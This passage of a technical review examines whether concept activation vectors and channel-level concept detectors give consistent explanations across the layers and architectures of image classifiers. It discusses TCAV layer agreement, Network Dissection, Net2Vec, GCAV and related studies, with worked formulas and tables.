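The definition is too strict to capture what people mean by "the same concept in two layers". The theorem applies to any vector, whether it represents stripes or points in a random direction. So if a CAV for "striped" is not exactly consistent, we learn something about the layers between the two being compared, but nothing about stripes.

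The definition also requires every entry of the later activation to match, including entries that don't affect the class in question. The proof covers all possible activations, but a network processes only a small part of them. If a channel is positive for every real image, ReLU never changes it, so a vector along this channel passes through unchanged.

The definition is too weak in another respect, because it concerns a step of fixed length, while sensitivity concerns tiny steps. In the sine example, a step of 1 in the earlier layer corresponds exactly to a step of 3 in the later one, but the function's slope at $a = 0.5$ is $3 - 2\pi = -3.28$. If the class score rises with the later activation, the sensitivity at this point is positive in the later layer and negative in the earlier one, even though the two vectors are consistent by this definition. This can't happen if the definition has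 to hold for every step length, because $f$ must then be linear along $v_1$.

It is more useful to measure how far two vectors are from being consistent and whether the difference matters for the explanation, as Nicolson and colleagues did.

### A dataset with known answers

Nobody knows for certain which concepts a network should use to classify a photograph of a zebra. Nicolson and colleagues therefore created Elements, a synthetic dataset in which the concepts define the classes. Each image is 256 by 256 pixels and contains four objects. Each object has a colour, shape and texture, and also varies in brightness, size, position and the exact placement of its texture.

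The standard version has six colours, five shapes (square, circle, triangle, plus and cross) and three textures (solid, spots and stripes). Each combination of two or three concepts of different kinds is a class, such as "striped squares" or "spotted cyan triangles", and an image can belong to several classes. The simple version has three colours and four shapes, which gives 69 classes (33 pairs and 36 triples).

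Because each image contains several objects, the network can't recognise "striped triangles" just by detecting stripes somewhere and a triangle somewhere else. It has to link the two concepts to the same object. Nicolson and colleagues trained a small network with six convolutional layers on the standard version, and it reached 99.98% accuracy on new images. They argue that a network this accurate must use the concepts as the class definitions require. They can also control which concepts occur together in training, for example by making only triangles red.

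The probe images are just as easy to control. To find a CAV for "red", Nicolson and colleagues generated images with four red objects of random shape and texture and compared them with ordinary images from the dataset.

### Measuring the inconsistency

The consistency error is the distance between the two sides of the definition:

$$\lVert f(a_1 + v_1) - (a_2 + v_2) \rVert .$$

Nicolson and colleagues shorten both vectors to 1% of the average length of an activation in their layer, so the changed activations stay close to natural ones. They then keep the earlier layer's CAV fixed and try different vectors in the later layer.

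One of these vectors is the ordinary CAV for the same concept. Another is an optimised vector, which starts as that CAV and is adjusted until the error is as small as possible. Its error estimates the lowest that any vector could achieve. For comparison at the high end of the error range, others are CAVs trained to separate two sets of random images, and completely random directions.

For "striped" in the penultimate convolutional layer of an ImageNet ResNet-50, the ordinary CAV had a lower error than the random vectors but a higher one than the optimised vector. The CAVs of the two layers therefore have something in common, although training them separately does not produce the best match. The optimised vector's error was still above zero, but different starting points led to nearly the same error, so the optimisation had probably found the minimum.

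The ReLU example shows why some error has to remain. If the two kinds of input are equally common, the later vector that minimises the average squared error for a small step is (1, −0.5), halfway between (1, −1) and (1, 0). Its error is 0.5 times the step size for every input.

Nicolson and colleagues also checked whether the vectors merely had the wrong length. When they varied the length of the later vector, the smallest error was not much lower than the error at 1%.

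They also fed the earlier CAV itself through the intermediate layers and used the result, $f(v_1)$, as the later vector. The error was again above zero, but this test is not very informative because a CAV is a difference between activations, and running it through the network as if it were an activation also adds the layers' constant terms. The average of $J(a)\,v_1$ over many images would be a fairer prediction.

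Nicolson and colleagues used DeepDream to see what the concept activation vectors (CAVs) represent. Their version starts from random noise and changes the image step by step to increase the match between its activation and the CAV. For the concept "car", the images showed box-like shapes in earlier layers and recognisable sections of cars in later ones. Nicolson and colleagues suggest that the layers represent different components of the same concept. This is plausible, but it rests on how people interpret a few images.

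### Layers that contradict each other

A large consistency error matters only if layers lead to different explanations, and in some cases the explanations conflict. For the class "solid red squares" in Elements, the scores for "cross" showed a positive influence in the fourth convolutional layer and a negative one in the fifth. Accuracy exceeded 93% in both layers, so it gives no reason to prefer either.

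Each image in the dataset has room for four objects, and every cross takes a place that a solid red square could have had, so the negative score fits the design of the images better than the positive one. The positive score could mean that the fourth layer uses crosses in an unexpected way that later layers correct, or that the CAV in that layer points in the wrong direction. Pahde and colleagues showed that the normal of an accurate classifier can give the wrong sign when the classifier compensates for an unrelated property. Repeating the test with pattern-based CAVs would help to separate the two explanations.

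The contradiction between layers was less direct in the ImageNet network. Classifiers recognised "striped" with more than 96% accuracy in every layer tested. In the second block of the final stage, stripes had a positive influence on both "tiger" and "leopard", while in earlier layers the classes appeared insensitive to stripes. Since leopards have spots rather than stripes, the later CAV may respond to patterned fur in general. In that case, the results differ between layers partly because vectors with the same label represent different things.

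Nicolson and colleagues also found this problem in a skin-cancer classifier. The CAV for "ruler" indicated a positive influence on the malignant class in one layer and a negative influence in another, although the two CAVs differed in accuracy by less than one percentage point. They concluded that the influence of rulers remained unclear. The negative result came from the last block of a ResNet-50. They exclude that block from their ImageNet tests because each CAV's score there is either 0 or 1, which is reason enough to give the negative result less weight.

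If the developer had inspected only one of these layers, the result would have looked clear. Nicolson and colleagues recommend training CAVs in several layers for this reason.

### How often do layers disagree?

Striking examples don't show how common the problem is, so Nicolson and colleagues introduced a layer agreement score. They call it the TCAV layer consistency score, but it measures agreement between explanations and not the consistency of vectors. For each concept and class, they count the layers whose TCAV score is above the null score for that layer. If $p$ is the share of layers above it, the agreement score is

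$$S = |2p - 1| .$$

Suppose an analyst tests eight layers and six have scores above the null. Then $p = 0.75$ and $S = 0.5$. If all eight scores are above the null, or all eight are below it, $S$ is 1. If four are above and four are below, $S$ is 0.

| | Elements (simple version) | ImageNet ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Combinations of class and concept | 690 | 96 |
| Mean agreement score | 0.841 | 0.868 |
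| Scores of 0.5 or less | 23% | 14% |
| Scores of exactly 0 | 5.5% | 2.1% |

The ImageNet results cover 6 classes and 16 concepts in eight blocks in the last two stages of the network. The share of layers that give the majority direction is $(1 + S)/2$, so the mean values of $S$ correspond to 92% of the layers in Elements and 93% in ImageNet. An analyst who picks one of these layers at random will therefore usually get the majority direction.

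Chance alone would produce much less agreement. If each of eight layers fell on either side of the null at random, the mean score would be 0.27, and 27% of the scores would be exactly 0.

The score can overstate agreement between layers. It includes only layers with a statistically significant result, so a concept that is significant in a single layer scores 1 because there is no other layer to compare it with. With two layers, chance alone gives a mean of 0.5. Neighbouring layers also share most of their computation, so their results are not independent. The score doesn't account for size either, so TCAV scores of 0.55 in one layer and 0.95 in the next count as full agreement.

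We also don't know how well the figures represent other cases. The ImageNet concepts include "sea", "bicycle" and "snow", the classes include "zebra" and "academic gown", and many pairs of concept and class therefore have no obvious connection. The tests also cover only the network's later layers. Adding early layers would probably lower the agreement, because classifiers generally recognised the concepts less well there.

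### Can noisy gradients explain the differences?

Measurement noise may also make a concept's representation appear to differ between two layers. Wenkmann and Garreau showed how much TCAV scores depend on the random images. Nicolson and colleagues reduced this source of noise by training 30 CAVs for each concept and layer. The gradient is a separate source of noise that affects some layers more than others.

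Mikriukov and colleagues measured the effect by smoothing the gradients, with a method called SmoothGrad. The intermediate layers of ResNet-50 matter most for the comparison with Nicolson and colleagues, who worked in the third and fourth stages. These are the results for full vectors, with the share of matching signs calculated from the published counts:

| Tested layer (stage.block) | 1.1 | 2.0 | 2.2 | 3.1 | 3.4 | 4.0 | 4.2 |
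|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average change in sensitivity | 31.3% | 17.5% | 19.5% | 18.0% | 12.8% | 5.8% | 0.7% |
| Cases with the same sign | 90.3% | 95.3% | 94.3% | 95.0% | 96.5% | 98.5% | 100% |

In the layers of interest, smoothing changed the sign of the sensitivity in at most 5% of cases. The effect on a TCAV score can be smaller, because changes from positive to negative offset changes in the other direction. In the shallowest layer, nearly 10% of the signs changed, but the share of positive sensitivities rose only from 48.9% to 49.8%. These shares combine three concepts, so the score of a single concept may have changed more.

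Noise of this size could push a score near the null across it, but would be very unlikely to turn a clearly positive score into a clearly negative one. Most of the strong contradictions between late layers must therefore have another cause, such as a changing Jacobian or CAVs that represent different things. This conclusion combines two studies that used different probe images, and SmoothGrad gives only an estimate.

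The improvement with depth was less regular in the object detector YOLOv5. For full vectors, smoothing changed the sensitivities by 27% to 31% in the first six of the ten tested layers, and by 11% to 16% in the last four. The signs matched in at least 91% of cases in all ten layers.

Mikriukov and colleagues tested three concepts on 500 images. In the deepest layer of ResNet-50, exactly 500 sensitivities were positive and 1,000 were negative, as we would expect if one concept had a positive sensitivity in every image and the other two in none. Almost nothing non-linear follows this layer, so the gradient hardly varies between images and smoothing can change little. A CAV that points in the wrong direction would give equally stable signs, so the near-perfect result for this layer is not a sign of a better explanation.

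### A better vector in each layer

Layers might agree if the vectors were constructed more carefully, so that each represented its concept well. In *Concept Boundary Vectors*, Walker (2024) uses only activations close to the boundary between two concepts. An algorithm picks pairs of activations, one from each concept, that mark this boundary. For each pair, Walker takes the difference between the activations and scales it to length 1. The concept boundary vector is the direction with the highest average cosine similarity to these differences.

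Walker tested the method on a small convolutional network that recognises handwritten digits, treating each digit as a concept. A vector from 6 to 0 should raise the score for 0 and lower the score for 6. In almost all cases, boundary vectors had a stronger effect on the target digit's score than ordinary CAVs did. Adding the vector between 1 and 2 to the vector between 2 and 3 should give roughly the vector between 1 and 3, and this also worked more often with boundary vectors.

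These results provide little evidence about agreement between layers, because Walker took all the vectors for this network from a single hidden layer. A strong effect on the class score is also not necessarily a consistent one. The theorem by Nicolson and colleagues covers every kind of vector, so no method of constructing vectors can make them exactly consistent across a ReLU.

Boundary vectors may even introduce a new difference between layers. The network changes the distances between activations as it processes them, so pairs of images that mark the boundary in one layer may not mark it in the next. The analyst would then be comparing vectors based on different images. Using the same image pairs in every layer would avoid this, but in some layers those pairs would no longer be close to the boundary.

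### One vector for all layers

He, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *GCAV*, take a more direct approach and combine the CAVs from all layers into one global vector. They do this in three stages:

1. For each layer, they train an autoencoder, a network that compresses a CAV into a shorter list of numbers and then reconstructs it. All the compressed CAVs have the same length.
2. They train another network to bring the compressed CAVs for one concept closer together across layers, and to push them away from CAVs trained on random images.
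3. They merge the results into one vector per concept, using a network that learns how to weight the layers.

The autoencoders can then turn the global vector back into a separate vector for each layer. He et al. calculated ordinary TCAV scores with these vectors for three image classifiers (ResNet50V2, GoogLeNet and MobileNetV2) and reported that the scores varied much less between layers.

The variation between layers fell in further tests with 500 images per concept. For "human" in the class "groom", the standard deviation fell from 0.18 to 0.06. For "bird" in "robin", it fell only from 0.13 to 0.10.

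But the third stage trains directly for lower variation. Its loss, the quantity that training minimises, is a weighted sum of the variance of the TCAV scores across layers and a penalty on vectors that move too far from the aligned CAVs of the second stage. He and colleagues give the variance three times as much weight as the penalty. Stable scores after this training show that the optimisation worked, but they are not independent evidence that the network represents the same concept in every layer.

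TCAV scores can easily agree across layers even if the vectors do not represent anything. A vector that scores 0.5 in every layer is meaningless, although its score does not vary. When training did not penalise changes to the original CAVs, the scores collapsed to about 0.5 in all layers.

The method's remaining settings also affect the score. For "striped" and "zebra" in the same GoogLeNet network, the mean score after alignment ranged from 0.51 to 0.84, depending on the weights of the loss terms and the length of the compressed vectors. A score of 0.51 would normally mean that stripes have no consistent influence on the zebra class, while 0.84 would mean that they have a strong one.

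He and colleagues also count it as a success that their method lowers the scores of concepts they consider irrelevant, such as "dotted" for zebras. But the network may respond to dots when it recognises zebras. If it does, a high score correctly describes an undesirable behaviour, and lowering the score makes the explanation less accurate. Testing this would require changing the dots in an image or in an activation and checking whether the zebra score changes.

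The evidence suggests that the alignment creates at least part of the agreement. Three tests could show whether the alignment also reveals a shared concept. The simplest is a mismatched control, which combines "striped" CAVs from the early layers with "dotted" CAVs from the late layers. If the scores become as stable as they do when all the CAVs are for the same concept, their stability is not evidence of a shared concept.

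The analyst could also calculate the consistency error of the aligned vectors, since the three training stages do not require a step along the vector in one layer to lead to a step along the vector in the next. If the alignment has found a direction that the network passes on from layer to layer, the error should be lower than for ordinary CAVs. Finally, the analyst could leave some classes out of the training and check whether the layers agree on those too.

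### Linking concepts between layers

*Visual Concept Connectome (VCC)* (Kowal, Wildes and Derpanis, 2024) looks for concepts in each layer separately, so a concept doesn't have to stay the same across layers. It then measures how concepts in earlier layers contribute to those in later layers, producing a graph that extends from the first chosen layer to the class score.

The method first divides each image into regions with similar activations in the last chosen layer, then divides these regions further using the layer below, and so on. In each layer, it groups similar regions from many images, and the centre of each group represents a concept. The method requires no labels, but people still have to interpret the groups.

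Kowal and colleagues link a concept in one layer to a concept in a later layer by training a CAV for the earlier concept. They then calculate whether a small step along this CAV moves the later layer's activation towards the centre of the later concept. TCAV uses the same calculation, but with a class instead of a later concept.

In one analysis of how VGG16 recognises tow trucks, the eighth convolutional layer had one group of image regions showing wheels and another showing asphalt. Both contributed to a group in the ninth layer that showed wheels on a road. An analyst who used a single vector for "wheel" across all layers would miss this change or treat it as noise.

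The method looks for concepts in a lower layer only within the regions it has found in the layer above, so the procedure itself tends to break large concepts into smaller ones. The link strengths are better evidence of a hierarchy because they depend on how the activations respond. Whether "wheel" in one layer is the same concept as "wheel" in another still depends on the names people give to the groups.

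The idea also works with labelled concepts and ordinary CAVs. For each image, the analyst can calculate

$$v_2 \cdot J(a)\,v_1 ,$$

which is positive if a small step along the earlier CAV produces a change in the direction of the later one. In the ReLU example, no later vector was exactly consistent with (1, −1). But with the compromise vector (1, −0.5), the link is 1.5 for the activation (1, 1) and 1 for (1, −1). It is positive for both inputs, even though the exact definition fails. The analyst could report the share of images with a positive link, and compare it with the share for random vectors and for CAVs of other concepts.

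This would reasonably test whether "striped" in one layer feeds into "striped" in another. It would not show that the two vectors represent the same thing, because a concept can also feed into a different one, as "wheel" feeds into "wheel on the road". Showing that they do would require a clearly stronger link to "striped" from "striped" than from "dotted" or "zigzagged".

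## Do different architectures represent the same concepts?

Researchers can trace a vector from one layer of a network to the next, but not from one network to another, so they usually compare how the networks respond to the same labelled images.

### Matching channels to labelled regions

In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) used this approach to compare AlexNet, GoogLeNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-152, four image classifiers of different depths. They looked for single channels that respond to a concept people have a word for. They probed the networks with Broden, a dataset they assembled from several existing collections. It covers 1,197 concepts, including colours, textures, objects and scenes, and most of its labels mark the exact pixels that show the concept.

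The method tests each channel in four steps:

1. It records the channel's activation map for every image in Broden.
2. It finds the threshold that the channel exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions in the dataset.
3. It enlarges each map to the size of the image and keeps the area above the threshold.
4. It compares this area with the labelled region for each concept.

The comparison uses the intersection over union (IoU), the number of pixels in both areas divided by the number in at least one of them:

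$$\mathrm{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cup L_c(x)|} ,$$

where $M_k(x)$ is the area in which channel $k$ is active in image $x$, and $L_c(x)$ is the area labelled with concept $c$. If the labels mark 1,000 striped pixels, the channel is active on 500 pixels, and 300 of those are striped, the IoU is 300/1,200 = 0.25. Bau and colleagues call a channel a detector if its IoU exceeds 0.04, and give it the label with the highest score. They then count the different concepts that have at least one detector in a layer, which they call unique detectors.

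A threshold of 0.04 is lenient, since two areas of equal size reach it by sharing just under 8% of their pixels. According to Bau and colleagues, other thresholds change the number of detectors but not the ranking of the networks.

The method also puts widespread concepts at a disadvantage. Every pixel in Broden has a colour label. If grey covered 20% of the pixels, a channel active only on grey would not count as a detector, because each channel exceeds its threshold at only 0.5% of positions, which would limit the IoU to about 0.5/20 = 0.025.

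Bau and colleagues also asked people to check the labels for an AlexNet trained to recognise places. Among the channels whose meaning people could agree on, raters accepted 37% of the automatic labels in the first convolutional layer and 71% in the fifth. For labels written by people, the figures were 82% and 91%. Comparisons between late layers are therefore more reliable than those between early layers.

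### Which networks have the most detectors?

In the last convolutional layer, ResNet-152 had the most unique detectors, followed by VGG-16, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017) added DenseNet-161, which came second. Both papers suggest that deeper architectures allow more detectors, but the order doesn't follow depth exactly. GoogLeNet has 22 layers and ranks below VGG-16, which has 16, and DenseNet-161 ranks below the slightly shallower ResNet-152.

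ResNet may also lead because it has more channels. Its last convolutional layer has 2,048 and AlexNet's has 256, which gives ResNet eight times as many chances to match a concept. When Zhou and colleagues divided the number of unique detectors by the number of channels, VGG-16 came first. But this ratio is biased against layers with many channels, since it falls whenever several channels match the same concept.

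Bau and colleagues tested the effect of width by giving AlexNet's last convolutional layer 768 channels instead of 256. The number of unique detectors rose considerably, while accuracy fell by half a percentage point. Widening the layer further to 1,024 or 2,048 channels made little difference. The wider network also lacked AlexNet's fully connected layers, so width may not explain the whole increase.

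The choice of layer affects the type of concept as well as the number. Zhou and colleagues counted the channels in the places network that people could describe, and sorted them by the kind of description:

| Convolutional layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All channels | 96 | 256 | 384 | 384 | 256 |
| Colour | 36 | 45 | 44 | 19 | 12 |
| Texture | 19 | 53 | 64 | 72 | 23 |
| Material | 0 | 2 | 2 | 9 | 8 |
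| Object part | 0 | 0 | 13 | 17 | 16 |
| Object | 2 | 22 | 109 | 127 | 114 |
| Scene | 0 | 4 | 15 | 14 | 21 |

Comparing an early layer of one architecture with a late layer of another could therefore make it seem that one network represents colours and the other objects, even if both represent colours in early layers and objects in late ones.

The training task also affects which detectors a network develops. Networks trained on places had more detectors than networks trained on ImageNet, perhaps because a scene contains many objects. Bau and colleagues also examined self-supervised networks, which learn from tasks that need no human labels, such as putting video frames in order. These networks had many texture detectors but few object detectors. A network that had learned to colour black-and-white photographs had almost no colour detectors, which makes sense because its input contained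 no colour.

Bau and colleagues then varied how they trained AlexNet on images of places. Three runs with different random seeds produced similar numbers of detectors. Without dropout, a technique that switches off random units during training, the network had more texture detectors and fewer object detectors. Batch normalisation, which keeps activations on a similar scale during training, significantly reduced the number of detectors, although accuracy rose from 50.0% to 50.5%.

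Zhou and colleagues also followed individual channels while retraining an ImageNet network on places. In the last convolutional layer, 139 of 256 channels kept their concept. When a places network was retrained on ImageNet, 135 did. One channel that had responded to white dogs ended up responding to waterfalls. Of the 117 channels that changed when the network learned places, 109 kept some similarity between the old and new concepts, most often in shape or texture.

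### What happens when the channels are mixed?

A concept can be present in a layer without having a channel of its own. Bau and colleagues tested how much the detectors depend on the channel axes by randomly rotating the activations of AlexNet's last convolutional layer, so that each new channel was a mixture of all 256 old ones. The rotated layer had 80% fewer unique detectors, and smaller rotations removed fewer.

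Such a rotation loses no information, because an adjusted next layer can reverse it, just as it can reverse a reordering of the channels. A CAV rotated along with the activations works as well as before, because their dot product doesn't change. An analyst looking for directions would therefore find "striped" just as easily, but might conclude that the concept had disappeared if they looked only for single channels.

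Zhou and colleagues confirmed that a network can learn from rotated activations. They froze the convolutional layers of an AlexNet and retrained the later layers, reaching 51.7% accuracy with rotation and 51.9% without. Godfrey and colleagues found that rotation clearly reduced accuracy, but in their experiment the next layer could not undo the rotation. The next layer in AlexNet can, because the rotation comes after the ReLU and the next step is a weighted sum.

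The rotation test rules out the explanation that detectors appear because almost any direction in the layer would match a concept. Training evidently favours the channel axes. But the test also makes low numbers of detectors hard to interpret. Bau and colleagues suspect that batch normalisation makes it easier for a network to rotate its axes during training. If so, their batch-normalised network may represent as many concepts as the others, but in mixtures of channels. Similarly, a developer who finds no "ruler" channel after switching architectures can't conclude that the new network doesn't represent rulers.

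### Concepts spread over several channels

Fong and Vedaldi (2018) argue in *Net2Vec* that looking at single channels favours cases that are easy to interpret. A layer usually has far fewer channels than the number of concepts a network needs. For example, AlexNet's last convolutional layer could have at most 256 unique detectors, whereas Broden has 1,197 concepts.

Instead of choosing one channel for each concept, Net2Vec learns a weight for every channel. To mark the region that shows a concept, it thresholds each channel's map as before and adds up the weighted results:

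$$M(x) = \sigma\Big(\sum_k w_k \, \mathbb{1}[A_k(x) > T_k]\Big) .$$

Here $A_k(x)$ is the activation map of channel $k$, $T_k$ is its threshold, and $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which turns the sum at each position into a number between 0 and 1. The method marks every position where this number is above one half. In a second task, Net2Vec predicts whether a concept appears anywhere in the image. It averages each channel over all positions and fits a logistic classifier to the averages, so the classifier's weights are essentially a 1D CAV.

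Fong and Vedaldi compared the weighted combination with the best single channel in each layer of an AlexNet trained on ImageNet. The table shows the share of concepts for which the combination did at least as well on new images:

| Convolutional layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marking the region | 91.6% | 86.8% | 84.0% | 82.3% | 75.7% |
| Detecting the concept in an image | 87.8% | 90.2% | 85.0% | 87.9% | 88.1% |

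A single channel is a special case of a weighted combination, so in principle the combination should never do worse. In practice it sometimes did, mainly for concepts with few training images and for very small objects. In the last layer, 103 of the 133 failures in the second task involved concepts with at most 20 positive training examples. Most of these failures therefore reflect overfitting and do not show that one channel is enough.

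How many channels a concept needs depends on the concept and the task. For marking image regions using the last layer, performance peaked at 8 channels for materials and object parts, 16 for objects and 128 for colours. For detecting concepts in whole images, about 15 channels were nearly enough for scenes, while most other categories needed up to 50.

Fong and Vedaldi also found that concepts share channels. One channel in the last layer responded to the torsos of sheep, horses and cows and was useful for all three animals, so the label "sheep" would describe only part of what it does.

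These findings are compatible with the rotation test, because training can favour the channel axes and still spread most concepts over several of them. For 82% of concepts in the last layer, Fong and Vedaldi found a significant correlation between how well a channel marked the concept on its own and how much positive weight it received in the combination, so single channels show part of the representation. *Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions in Vision DNN Feature Spaces* (2023) uses the single channel only as one of its baselines, alongside Net2Vec vectors with all channels and with 16.

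Combining channels improved performance by a factor of two to four in networks trained with labels and by a factor of five to six in self-supervised ones. Bau and colleagues may therefore have found few object detectors in self-supervised networks partly because concepts in those networks are spread over more channels.

Comparisons between architectures also depend on the size of the activation map. At first, GoogLeNet did worse than VGG-16 at marking concepts, but its last layer has a grid of only 7 by 7 positions, compared with 14 by 14 in VGG-16. GoogLeNet did better when Fong and Vedaldi used an earlier layer with the finer grid, so the apparent difference between the architectures was largely due to resolution.

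### Comparing relations between concepts

The weight vectors of two networks have different axes, but each network also has its own pattern of similarities between concepts. For example, "dog" may be close to "cat" and far from "house" in both networks. Fong and Vedaldi put the normalised vectors for all concepts into the rows of a matrix $W$ and compute

$$d(W) = WW^{\top} ,$$

a table of the cosine similarities between all pairs of concepts. The distance between two networks is the squared difference between their tables. Reordering the channels does not affect it, because both vectors in each pair change in the same way.

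They compared eleven networks this way, using 501 concepts. For detecting concepts in whole images, the network trained to track objects and the one trained to predict sounds differed clearly from the others. Both were based on AlexNet, so the training task can change how concepts relate to each other even if the architecture stays the same.

Two networks may have similar tables partly because of the probe images. In AlexNet, the nearest concepts to "bedroom" were "headboard" and "bed", with cosine similarities of 0.90 and 0.85. Beds appear in most pictures of bedrooms, so a classifier for either concept has to separate nearly the same images. Any network from which a classifier can detect these objects could therefore produce similar vectors for the two concepts. Removing pictures that show both concepts would reveal how much of the agreement comes from the networks.

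### Do people find some architectures easier to understand?

Network Dissection can only recognise concepts in its vocabulary. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) avoided this limit by testing whether people could predict a channel's behaviour. Participants saw nine images that activated a channel strongly and nine that activated it weakly, then decided which of two new images would activate it more. Guessing gives a score of 50%.

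The researchers drew 767 units at random from layers throughout nine models. The models included the convolutional networks GoogLeNet, ResNet-50, DenseNet-201 and the more recent ConvNeXt, as well as vision transformers. In the convolutional networks, a unit was one channel. About 30 people saw each unit.

With natural images, participants scored around 80% for every model. Most differences between models were not statistically significant, and none of the newer models was easier to understand than GoogLeNet. Participants scored slightly lower for ConvNeXt and the vision transformers. The sample size was chosen to detect differences of about ten percentage points, so smaller ones may well exist.

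Network Dissection found far more detectors in ResNet than in GoogLeNet, which seems to conflict with this result, but the two studies measured different things. Zimmermann and colleagues measured how predictable a typical channel is, while Bau and colleagues counted how many different labels a whole layer can match. A layer with twice as many channels may have more detectors even if each channel is no easier to understand. The studies also used different ResNets and different layers.

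Predictability is also weak evidence that the networks share concepts, because people could score 80% on a channel for dogs in one network and on a channel for car wheels in another. The task was also fairly easy, because the two test images came from the extremes of each channel's activation range. When Zimmermann and colleagues used slightly less extreme images for two of the networks, the scores dropped sharply. High scores on the original task therefore don't show that people understood how a channel responds to ordinary images.

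*Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) reports larger differences. It uses computed measures, such as how clear and how similar a component's example images are, and checks them in user studies. By these measures, interpretability differs strongly between common pretrained models. Vision transformers usually score lower, as do smaller or less accurate convolutional networks. The result for transformers fits the human tests fairly well, but the result for smaller networks does not, since GoogLeNet was the smallest model that Zimmermann and colleagues tested. Whether architectures differ in interpretability therefore depends partly on how researchers measure it.

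### Similar stability in different layers

CAVs offer another way to compare architectures, because they use all channels and come with labels. Mikriukov and colleagues calculated their stability score, separability multiplied by run consistency, for six networks. These are the highest scores for 1D vectors:

| Network | Concepts | Most stable layer tested | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | Head, torso, legs | 6 of 10 | 0.915 |
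| Faster R-CNN | Head, torso, legs | 9 of 10 | 0.882 |
| SSD | Head, torso, legs | 6 of 10 | 0.909 |
| ResNet-50 | Stripes, zigzags, dots | 5 of 7 | 0.900 |
| SqueezeNet | Stripes, zigzags, dots | 7 of 7 | 0.876 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | Stripes, zigzags, dots | 6 of 7 | 0.885 |

The first three networks are object detectors and the others are image classifiers. The concepts and images differed between the two groups, so only comparisons within a group are informative.

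Within each group, the best scores differ by less than 0.04. The choice of layer matters much more. In SSD, for example, stability ranges from 0.647 in the first tested layer to 0.909 in the sixth. In the fourth tested layer of each detector, SSD scores 0.841 and Faster R-CNN at most 0.55, because Faster R-CNN's F1 score there is 0.550. An analyst who compared only those layers might attribute this gap to architecture, but it nearly disappears when each network is tested at its best layer.

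The differences between some layers in the table are too small to establish which layer is best without an estimate of the uncertainty. SSD's fifth layer scored 0.905, only 0.004 below its sixth. For SqueezeNet, the sixth layer's published F1 score of 0.948 and run consistency of 0.924 multiply to 0.876, the same score as the seventh layer's.

Similar stability is also weak evidence that two networks share concepts, because each score compares a network only with itself. One network could separate legs from heads by shape and another by the colour of trousers, and both could still produce accurate and repeatable CAVs.

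### Do the concepts cover the same parts of an image?

*Revealing Similar Semantics Inside CNNs* (Mikriukov, Schwalbe and colleagues, 2023) directly compared the responses of the same three detectors. All three were trained on MS COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs. This helps to isolate the effect of architecture, although the training runs also differed in other ways.

Mikriukov and colleagues' first measure uses ICE, a concept discovery method based on matrix factorisation, to find frequent activation patterns in each layer. Each pattern produces a heat map for every image. They rescale these maps to values between 0 and 1, enlarge them to the same size and keep the areas above 0.25. The similarity of two patterns is the average intersection over union (IoU) of these areas over 100 test images.

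Five patterns were extracted from each layer of three networks on CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits. In the best-matching layers, the patterns corresponded one to one across the networks, and people could name them as hair, upper face, lower face, neck and background. In layers that matched less well, some patterns had several counterparts or none.

The results were less clear for photographs of people from MS COCO. Mikriukov and colleagues extracted ten patterns per layer, but human viewers could not interpret some of them, and some had no counterpart in the other networks. The clearest matches were legs, head and background. Mikriukov and colleagues attribute the less clear results to the greater variety of the images and recommend using similar-looking images for such comparisons.

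However, similar-looking images also make it easier for two patterns to overlap well without representing the same concept. In the portraits, hair is nearly always at the top and the neck at the bottom, so patterns that respond only to position could overlap well without representing hair or necks. A simple check is to compare one network's area for each portrait with the other network's area for a different portrait. If the overlap stays nearly as high, it mostly reflects the layout of the photographs.

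Mikriukov and colleagues inspected many layers and reported the combination with the clearest match, which may also have raised the agreement. Testing that combination on new portraits would show whether the match holds beyond the images used to choose it.

### Do the networks rank images in the same way?

The second measure starts with labelled concepts. For each layer, Mikriukov and colleagues train a 1D CAV and calculate its cosine similarity to the activation of every test image. They then correlate the results from two layers:

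$$r_{u,w} = \mathrm{corr}_x\big(\cos(v_u, a_u(x)),\; \cos(v_w, a_w(x))\big) .$$

The vectors $v_u$ and $v_w$ represent the same concept in layers $u$ and $w$, which may belong to different networks. The final score is the average correlation over all concepts. Each cosine is calculated within one layer, so the measure works for layers with different numbers of channels and doesn't require a linear map between the networks.

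Suppose four images have cosine similarities of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 to "head" in one network, and 0.02, 0.04, 0.06 and 0.08 in the other. The correlation is 1, although the second network's values are only a fifth as large. The correlation therefore shows whether two networks place the images in the same order with the same relative spacing, but not how strongly the images match the concept.

Mikriukov and colleagues compared concept vectors between networks using 200 images from MS COCO. Vectors for parts of the face correlated more strongly between networks than vectors for parts of the body, and over a wider range of layers. They suggest that the networks represent parts of the face, which are simpler concepts, more effectively.

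Another possible explanation is that all four vectors simply rank images by how clearly they show a face, since hair, necks and both halves of a face usually appear together. The same could happen with heads and torsos. The analyst could test this by correlating "head" in one network with "torso" in the other. Only if the correlation between the two "head" vectors were clearly higher would it indicate that the networks share the concept of a head. Even then, the measure would not show that they use the concept in the same way, because it doesn't involve their outputs.

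### Does the same relative depth hold the same concept?

Mikriukov and colleagues conclude that similar concepts appear at a similar relative depth, which is a layer's position as a fraction of the network's depth. The stability results seem to contradict this, since the best layer was the sixth of ten in two detectors and the ninth in the third. Their own best match on the portraits also seems to contradict it. In their list of eleven layers per network, numbered 0 to 10, the matching layer is number 3 in YOLOv5 and number 9 in Faster R-CNN. The SSD layer isn't on the list but falls between numbers 5 and 6.

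Much of this disagreement comes from the choice of layers. The claim concerns the backbone, the part of a detector that processes the image before other parts locate the objects. But in the public code for YOLOv5, the backbone ends with module 9, so five of the eleven listed layers come after it. Four of the SSD layers are among those added to VGG-16 for detection. All eleven Faster R-CNN layers are in the backbone.

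The next table gives each layer's approximate position within the backbone, where 0 is the first module and 1 the last. For SSD, positions are based only on the 13 convolutional layers of VGG-16.

| | YOLOv5 | SSD | Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most stable vectors | 0.89 | 0.8 | 0.81 |
| Best match on portraits | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
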